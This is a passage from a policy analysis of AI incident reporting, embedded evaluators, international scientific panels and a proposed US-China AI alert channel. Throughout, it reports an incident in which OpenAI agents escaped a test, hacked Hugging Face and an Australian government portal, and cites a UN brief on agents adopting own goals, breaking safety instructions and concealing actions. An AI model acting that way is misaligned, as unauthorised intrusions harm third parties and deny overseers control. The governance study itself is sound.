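A report contains only what the company has noticed and chosen to write down, so some reformers want outsiders to work inside the companies. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that the US government place auditors in AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They also wanted officials to interview staff regularly and run a hotline. In the emergency scenario they describe, worried employees see the danger coming but do not know whom to call.

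By September 2026 several AI companies were calling for embedded evaluators themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make the arrangement credible:

- Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
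- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and they may publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove sensitive details only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues if their findings are unwelcome.
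- Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, apart from sensitive customer data, and can talk to employees in private.

METR's work on the Hugging Face case met some of these conditions but not others. Its investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They saw more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data. But OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, and it could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes a removal.

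METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected their judgement while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is better evidence for the objection that evaluators depend on their hosts than anything critics have produced, because it comes from the evaluators themselves.

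The forum's conditions only partly answer the objection. Secure funding and legal protection would help an evaluator who feared bankruptcy or a lawsuit, but METR's investigators feared that companies would stop asking them for evaluations. A voluntary arrangement cannot remove that fear, but a law requiring companies to admit evaluators could. Chan and colleagues suggest considering such a law and compare it to US supervision of nuclear plants and banks, which cannot turn inspectors away.

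METR has since said that a full investigation would require running all the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would take time, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

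Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber security agency, has proposed a risk council that would meet every week. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether an event is serious enough to justify a call. The council would have met at least six times between the first sighting in May and the break-in at Hugging Face. Those meetings would have helped only if somebody had mentioned the message board, and the people at OpenAI with the authority to speak for the company did not understand its importance. A council would probably work best with embedded evaluators who could report such findings to it directly.

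### Secrets, leaks and too many reports

Companies fear that the government will expose their trade secrets, but the law can reduce that risk. California's statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires officials to give strong consideration to trade secrets before passing a report on. Most incident reports also need little commercial detail. For example, a company can report that an agent reached the internet without describing how it trained the agent.

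The spending figures that Chan and colleagues want are more sensitive, because a rival could infer a company's strategy from them. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. That would work for common incidents, but fewer than a dozen companies train the most advanced models, and officials watching for an intelligence explosion would need to know which one was accelerating. Keeping the spending figures confidential would therefore require strict limits on who may read them.

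A leaked capability report could do more damage than a leaked trade secret, since it would show spies and criminals which model was worth stealing. To limit this risk, the disclosure plan would collect as little information as possible and guard it closely. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to help. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, did much to explain the Hugging Face breach once OpenAI had described it publicly. Publishing vague summaries and keeping the details confidential would preserve some of that benefit.

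Over-reporting is a more practical worry. If companies face penalties for staying silent and nobody has defined a dangerous capability precisely, their lawyers will tell them to report everything. The American hotline for child sexual abuse material has already struggled to manage the reports it receives. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, a hundred times the most that the proposed coordinator was expected to handle in a year. Limiting reports to a short list of observable events would keep the numbers down. A two-stage report would also help. The company would send a brief notice at once, and a full account only when it had dealt with the problem or officials asked for one.

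Arnold and Llerena support that two-stage approach, but they think events like the Hugging Face breach may not need fast reports. They wrote before OpenAI published its dates. A full account could have waited until August, but the alert of 27 June could not, because the next two weeks were the last chance to prevent the attack.

Bad rules could also make companies look less carefully for risks. If the duty to report begins with a risk assessment, a company can avoid it by assessing less, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for the assessments as well. The present system already puts open companies at a disadvantage. After OpenAI described the breach, California's attorney general opened an investigation. A US senator did too, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A company that had not disclosed a similar event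 would have faced neither investigation. If every frontier developer had to report, openness would no longer single a company out, but officials would still need inspectors or whistleblowers to discover which companies had stayed silent.

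## The case for a shared international scientific assessment

When a company reports a dangerous ability to officials in California or London, it informs one government. Other governments hear about it second-hand, if at all, and must decide whether to trust a foreign company and the officials who checked its claim. Most cannot check the claim themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

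Supporters of a shared assessment want scientists from many countries to examine the evidence together and publish their conclusions. Governments could then agree on what an AI model can do, even if they disagree about policy. For example, two ministers might accept that a model finds software flaws faster than human specialists, while one wants to restrict it and the other wants to buy it. Without a shared assessment, they would still be arguing about whether the model could do this.

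Countries that do not build frontier models most need a shared assessment. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, said in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which leaves everyone else with a lot of questions.

### The climate precedent

The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses authors from among them. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review, then a second draft on which both experts and governments comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt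 with about 78,000 comments.

The authors also write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet with the authors and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. Delegates can change the wording, but the authors make sure the summary still agrees with the report's chapters. Governments accept the full report without rewriting it. Each of the last two rounds of reports took about seven or eight years.

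Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, because its own delegates agreed to them. It also lets delegates remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income level from the IPCC's summary on reducing emissions, but the figures stayed in the full report.

The AI bodies have copied the IPCC's reliance on existing research, its wide membership and its rule against recommending policies, but they have rejected government approval and the long assessment cycle. The UN panel had full discretion over its report, and the *International AI Safety Report* was written with the same discretion. Neither report therefore has the commitment that government approval creates, and no government has had to agree to any of the UN panel's findings.

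Scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments use an assessment only if it takes account of political realities. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, calls this balance fragile in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* and warns that institutions that lose it also lose their authority.

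### Three bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* came first. Thirty countries commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, published the first full edition in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026. The UN panel has a wider remit that includes jobs, schools and farming as well as safety. The third body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links government institutes that test AI and works on testing methods.

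| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses | Agree on methods for testing advanced AI |
| Members | About 100 experts | 40 experts from all UN regions, appointed for three years | Institutes from nine countries and the EU |
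| Independence | The writers control the content | Members serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions from governments | Members are public bodies and answer to their governments |
| Speed | Yearly, with updates in between | Yearly, with briefs when needed | Its first guidance document appeared about 20 months after its founding |
| Unreleased models | Uses published evidence | Uses existing research | No shared access; some members have their own agreements with companies |

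The two assessments are not fully independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including for the "evidence dilemma". Their agreement on a conclusion is therefore weaker support for it than agreement between two independent teams would be.

### What the UN panel found

The panel's members took office in February 2026, first met in March and published their preliminary report in July. They found that AI capabilities were still improving quickly and possibly accelerating. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

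The panel's evidence on computer security is more concrete. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software. The best models succeeded in 83.1% of its tasks in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. In 2025, Firefox's developers fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026, with help from advanced models, they fixed 423. Attackers with the same models could have looked for those bugs too.

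The panel had older evidence on research ability, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. On the RE-Bench test, AI agents did better than human researchers on engineering tasks lasting up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel treated these results as a lower bound because models had improved since. That is sensible, but it doesn't give ministers an estimate of the upper bound.

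The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including laws, technical standards and codes of ethics. Companies run most of them, and few people measure whether they work. Frontier developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each developer defines its own thresholds and nobody outside the company verifies them. Many rules call for human oversight without specifying when a person must be able to step in or what they must be able to reverse.

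The panel also concluded that testers should examine an AI system as people use it, together with its tools, surroundings and users. A model that is harmless in a chat window may behave differently when it has a password and internet access.

The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but it called a permanent UN platform for talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers a promising option. Readers may reasonably discount that suggestion a little because it came from a UN body.

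### Geneva and the next report

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the panel, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes. The panel assesses the science, and governments and others discuss it at the Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel one hour to present its report to the full meeting. Over 30 of the panel's 40 members planned to attend, according to the United Nations.

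Attendance was high, though accounts differ. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil society group that follows digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries.

The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, Tammsaar and Egriselda López of El Salvador, but no binding commitment. CADE lists its recurring themes as narrowing the gaps between countries, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating more widely. The list does not include spotting dangerous capabilities early. Delegates had heard the panel warn that safeguards were falling behind, but most represented countries whose immediate problem is getting access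 to AI at all.

The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel plans to consult more scientists before then and to publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

### From safety institutes to measurement

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group took its present name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

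CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the network's new name to a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable testing. Politics probably mattered too, since both the British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, and governments can agree on how to score tests even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

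The Network has also tested models jointly. In an exercise led by Singapore, institutes checked whether the safeguards of two open-weight models held in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, including requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, attempts to obtain private information or infringe intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and a language model both graded the answers.

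The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the automated grader was more reliable in some tests than others. An institute that tested only in English would have missed the differences between languages. The UN panel also reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Any institute could download the two models used in this exercise, but testing an unreleased model this way would require its developer to trust ten public bodies at once, and the exercise did not show that any developer would.

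After San Diego, the members published a list of practices they agree on and questions they have not settled, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for independent testers who use existing tests and let software, often another language model, grade the answers.

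A tester first writes down why she is running the test and exactly what she wants to measure. She then looks for an existing test that measures it, and checks that the questions are not too easy and were not in the model's training data. Before relying on an automated grader, she compares its marks with human marks on a sample of answers.

The guidance on comparing results is the most useful part for governments. Suppose a French institute reports that a model answers 60% of a set of cyber security questions correctly, while a Japanese institute reports 45%. The scores could differ even if the model has not changed, because the institutes may have marked answers differently, worded their prompts differently or given the model different amounts of time to reason. The Network wants everyone to mark in the same way every time. But if the purpose is to find out the most a model can do, each tester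 should look for the prompt wording that brings out its best performance, because a clumsy prompt can hide an ability, and should record every change.

That advice would help two governments avoid a false alarm or a false sense of security. But the document leaves out tests of AI agents, including the kind that broke into Hugging Face, as well as attempts to break safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so the Network has agreed on how to run some tests of models but not yet on what scores should cause concern.

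AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names AI agents as the priority for further guidance. Singapore's institute has already written about testing whole systems, and France's advises testers to ask at the outset which results would change a decision. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for publishing enough about a test for others to understand and trust the results, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

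### Whether yearly reports are too slow

The UN panel's next report is due ten months after its first. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, models will by then be able to complete tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long. A government that waited for the next report would be planning for models that were no longer the most capable.

Supporters reply that news need not wait for the annual report. The *International AI Safety Report* issued an update in October 2025, between its two editions, on advances in models that reason at length. The UN panel published its first brief, about the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September 2026. That was two months after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, and less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR published their investigations. This was quick for forty scientists from all over the world, but the brief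 explained something that had already happened and was not an early warning.

Working fast also makes errors more likely. According to the preliminary report's executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The section on the economy gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. The error does not affect any finding about AI capabilities, but a long review usually catches such mistakes, and a government that disliked the report could use this one to dismiss the findings.

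### Whether consensus softens the warning

When forty people must agree on a text, they may weaken it until none of them objects. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has tried to avoid this by recording disagreements and requiring only broad consensus, so no member has to endorse every point. Its September brief was direct about the risks. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release for the brief, warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It added that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

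The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI would stay controllable. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Bengio, at the launch, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. Joëlle Barral, another member, thought that investing in fear was "not that helpful". Barral is also an executive at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in keeping the public calm. She may still be right, but a panel that includes frontier developers' staff should expect questions about conflicts of interest.

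The preliminary report's list of possible futures is better evidence of softening. For the long term, the panel mentions self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology, but it gives no dates or probabilities for them and no signs that would show they were getting closer. IPCC authors grade their confidence in their main findings and define terms such as "very likely" as ranges of probability. AI experts disagree more than climate scientists do, so the panel would find it hard to agree on a single estimate. It could still publish the range of its members' estimates and the observations that would change each of them. Governments could use this information to plan despite the disagreement.

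### Whether a panel without private data adds anything

The UN panel's mandate is to assess existing research, and it has no right to inspect companies. These limits showed in its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports from the brief that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, figures METR had already published in August. Experts who had read METR's account would have learned few new facts from the panel.

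A health ministry in a small country probably had not read METR's account and had no one on staff who could tell whether to believe it. A shared assessment is valuable to such readers because scientists with no stake in OpenAI judge the evidence and present it alongside other research. The co-chairs described their July report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

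Public evidence can also be enough to identify a danger before it does harm. On 20 February 2026, at a session on the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk. He described systems that work for long periods, use the internet and people's credentials, and interact with one another (summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face began almost five months later and closely fitted his description. But he had warned about agents in general, which gave nobody a particular reason to inspect OpenAI's test environment.

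UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to work with the panel. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the policy research group IAPS, suggests that the Network could supply technical skill and faster procedures, while UN bodies supply legitimacy and include more countries. An institute that had tested an unreleased model might give the panel a short finding without the confidential details. The developer would probably have to consent, so this would work best for findings it did not mind sharing.

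### Whether the UN should do this at all

The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026, in keeping with its wider opposition to international control of AI. It also withheld support from that month's *International AI Safety Report*. A shared account of the facts is less useful if the government of the country with the most frontier developers does not accept it.

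The panel can avoid part of this problem because its members do not represent their governments. It includes two scientists from the United States and two from China, and a finding they all accept is harder to dismiss as propaganda from either side. Chinese reactions have been positive. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching agreement so quickly across countries and disciplines. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the launch at length and without criticism, though some people in Washington will not see Beijing's approval as a reason to support the panel.

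American and Chinese government testers have less contact with each other than the two countries' scientists do. CAISI belongs to the Network, which has no Chinese member, and the UN panel has no testers. If an American institute found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could not share the result with its Chinese counterparts through any of the three bodies.

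## The case for incident alerts between governments

Governments can agree to warn each other when something goes wrong, even if their testers have no contact. An alert channel, an agreed line for such warnings, is the least demanding form of cooperation on AI. Rivals only have to want to know when an accident might look like an attack. They do not have to agree on how dangerous AI is, admit inspectors or slow their companies down.

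A government could easily mistake runaway AI agents for an attack by another state. A power company that finds intruders in its network can see which machines they came from and what they did, but not whether anybody ordered the intrusion. State hackers and agents that have escaped from a test may leave the same traces. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in November 2026 the researcher Christopher LaRoche described a scenario in which agents reach sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

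Analysts disagree about how much trust this requires. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that two countries can set up alerts without trusting each other, because they need only admit that they share some weaknesses. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects nothing substantive until trust has grown. Each is probably right about a different kind of message. A government reveals little by saying "those agents are ours, and we are shutting them down", but more by explaining how they got out.

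### The hotline and the accidents agreement

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline because letters between the two leaders had taken hours to send, translate and deliver during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose teleprinters over telephones because a written message is less likely to be misunderstood and gives the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent regular test messages.

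During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet observers could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

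The hotline left each side to decide when to use it. In September 1971 the two countries added specific duties in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to tell the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to report unidentified objects or signs of interference picked up by its warning systems, and to announce launches of missiles that would travel beyond its territory towards the other country.

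The agreement did not limit the number of weapons or provide for inspections. The first limits on long-range missiles came eight months later. This shows that rivals can agree on alerts before they agree on limits, though it does not prove that the alerts led to the limits.

### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations of 2005 bind almost every country and require them to report certain outbreaks to a central body, the World Health Organization (WHO). A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if at least two of four criteria are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Countries must always report a few diseases, including smallpox.

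Each country keeps an office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO can also ask a country about reports from doctors, journalists or other governments, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO's director-general takes expert advice before deciding whether to declare an international emergency.

Covid-19 tested these rules. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a public notice from health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, about a day late. It had told other governments by 5 January. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of the month, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, 30 days after it learned of the cluster.

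An independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. It also called February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen. The first warning travelled quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards, while China held back details, experts debated whether to declare an emergency and governments hesitated. An AI alert system could fail in the same way even if every first notice arrived on time.

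In 2024 governments amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026, so it would probably not welcome a similar body for AI.

### Which incidents suit which model

The hotline suits incidents that one government might blame on another, while the health regulations suit dangers that spread, where every country needs the warning and no single rival is under suspicion.

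| Incident | Hotline and 1971 agreement | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test in one country and enter a power company's network in another | Good fit, because the victim may suspect an attack | Useful later, if other countries use the same agents |
| A military drone guided by AI crosses a border by mistake | Good fit | Poor fit |
| An open-weight model turns out to help novices make a dangerous virus | Poor fit, because people everywhere can download it | Good fit |
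| A fault in a popular model disrupts banks in many countries | Useful if somebody suspects sabotage | Good fit |
| An unreleased model begins to complete week-long research projects | No fit | No fit |

The last row covers the hypothetical research model from March. Governments would not learn of it through either system, because nothing has gone wrong. Alerts can reduce the danger from accidents, but a government that wants to learn about breakthroughs also needs company reports or tests.

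### What the United States and China have put in writing

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry to confirm that Beijing had agreed to a hotline. TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the journalist to the departments responsible.

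Both governments issued written statements after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet in November. The White House fact sheet is similar but calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

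On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue with the United States, but wanted the UN to remain the main forum for governing AI. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that the journalist who had asked the question suggested the new channel reflected American thinking, since China had previously favoured broad rules agreed among many countries, while Washington had favoured a narrow warning system. An alert channel does not prevent China from pursuing broader rules at the UN.

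Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel.

At least part of the promised round of dialogue was still to come after that summit. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next dialogue as due in November. Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as the 27th. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or what it produced. The written record of the channel therefore consists mainly of the September commitment to set it up.

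### What officials have said aloud

Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Either side should be able to promptly warn the other about an incident involving its own models. A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

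After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

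Bessent also claimed that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. In one interview, covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applied the rule to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation". A drone strike on one vehicle might fall under the first version but not the second. Spoken promises can still show what leaders want, but in a dispute, neither government could point to an agreed text.

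It is also unclear which line an AI alert would use. Bessent, a finance minister, leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and UDN reports that officials are preparing it within the trade talks. The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communications, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, although The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress and divisions within the US administration. A warning about a stray drone would probably go to the military, and one about a bank to the Treasury. One about an intrusion into a power grid could go to either. If the AI line is linked to trade, a quarrel over tariffs could also close it just as relations worsen.

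### What a working channel needs

VOA asked several specialists what would make the channel usable. Their answers, together with the older systems and one comment made elsewhere, suggest six requirements:

- A definition of a reportable incident. In written comments to the news agency AFP, which The Straits Times carried, the investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel should begin with accidents, because a government is unlikely to report its own attack.
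- A severity threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but many more of them.
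- Named staff at both ends, available at all hours. Triolo wants technical specialists, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Sisson would send anything that affects nuclear command systems quickly to both leaders.
- A deadline for the first message and another for the reply.
- Protection for what governments share. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on this.
- A duty on companies to inform their own government. Triolo would put this first, since officials cannot pass on what nobody has told them.

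Neither government has publicly settled any of the six points. Definitions and deadlines would be fairly easy to write, because the governments could adapt wording from the 1971 agreement and the health regulations. Imposing a duty on companies would be harder, because in the United States it would probably require a law from Congress.

### A sample threshold and alert

The rule below is an invented example that borrows the "two out of four" test from the health regulations.

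A company informs its own government within 24 hours of seeing an AI system act outside its authorisation on a computer network, even if the company does not yet know why. Officials then have 24 hours to answer four questions:

1. Has the system entered a network in the other country without permission?
2. Does that network belong to a government, hospital, bank, or supplier of power, water or communications?
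3. Could the other country mistake the activity for a deliberate attack?
4. Is the activity continuing, or is the company unsure that it has stopped?

Two positive answers require an alert before the 24 hours are up. Anything that touches nuclear command or missile warning systems requires one within an hour, whatever the other answers. A first alert might read:

> This alert is only an illustration. At 03:10 UTC today, AI agents run by a company in our country entered the appointment system of a hospital group in yours. The company was testing the agents and had not authorised this. No part of our government ordered it. The company stopped the agents at 09:40 UTC, but cannot yet rule out that copies are still running. We attach the internet addresses they used, so that you can block them and check our account. Please preserve your records and tell us at once if the activity continues. We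 will send an update within 12 hours.

The message leaves out the model's name, how the company trained it and how the agents escaped. The hospital does not need these facts to protect itself, and they are the ones a rival would most want. The sender also says what it does not know, because waiting for a full explanation would make the alert too late to be useful.

The rule deliberately has companies report more to their own governments than those governments share abroad. For example, OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving on the company's own network before the Hugging Face break-in. Under this rule, US officials would have heard about the misbehavior, but foreign governments probably would not have.

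### The Medicare portal in Australia

A test case from outside the US-China relationship came in 2026, when Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, which VOA describes as a government health data portal. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government one.

The sample rule's first two questions are easy to answer because the agent entered a foreign network without permission and the network belonged to a government. Those answers are enough for an alert, even without evidence that the agent took or changed data. Kyle Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm might not have led to an alert, because nobody can establish harm until investigators have examined the system.

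VOA gives no dates for the agent's access, its discovery or the notice to Australian officials, so its account does not show how long the warning took. Two delays should be assessed separately. The first, from the agent's access until OpenAI understood what had happened, reflects how well the company monitors its agents. The second, from then until the notice, is the only part that an alert rule can shorten directly.

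The Hugging Face case shows how much time can pass before a company links an incident to its own agents. OpenAI took nine days to make that connection. If it had taken as long in Australia, the sample rule would have allowed the company and the US government up to two more days to pass on the news, so Australian officials could have waited 11 days. Cutting both deadlines to 12 hours would have saved only one day, while better monitoring inside the company could have saved far more.

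The incident also shows the limits of a direct channel between two governments. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have carried this warning, and Australia does not have a comparable agreement with every country whose companies run AI agents. Australia is an American ally, so it can at least expect the United States to take its calls. A smaller country without such ties would gain more from a system modelled on the health regulations, in which one report goes to every country.

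### False alarms, misuse and silence

Officials who receive too many alerts may stop reading them carefully. A serious false alarm could lead a government to disconnect hospitals or ports that were never in danger. Supporters can reply that an alert does not have to require action, and that the sender can state how certain it is and withdraw the alert later. A threshold for sending alerts also helps, although nobody knows yet how many incidents would meet it.

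Alerts can also prevent false alarms, provided that they reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had informed Russia weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers worked out that the rocket posed no threat. An AI alert could fail in the same way if a foreign ministry received it but didn't pass it on.

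Misuse of alerts is harder to prevent. A government could attack a rival's network and then falsely report that some agents had escaped. Bessent has already alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks, so many American officials would doubt a Chinese claim that an attack was accidental. A government might also demand technical details on the pretext of investigating an incident. An alert should therefore contain facts that the recipient can check on its own network, and both sides should agree that reporting an accident does not excuse it. A government could still lie, but it would have to supply addresses and times that matched the victim's records and help to stop the attack.

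An alert system is most likely to fail because incidents go unreported. In November 2021, South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. Within days, Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. An AI company or its government could expect similar treatment, such as export controls or lawsuits. Governments could promise not to treat an alert as an admission of guilt. This would encourage reporting of small accidents, but governments might not keep the promise after an incident in which people died.

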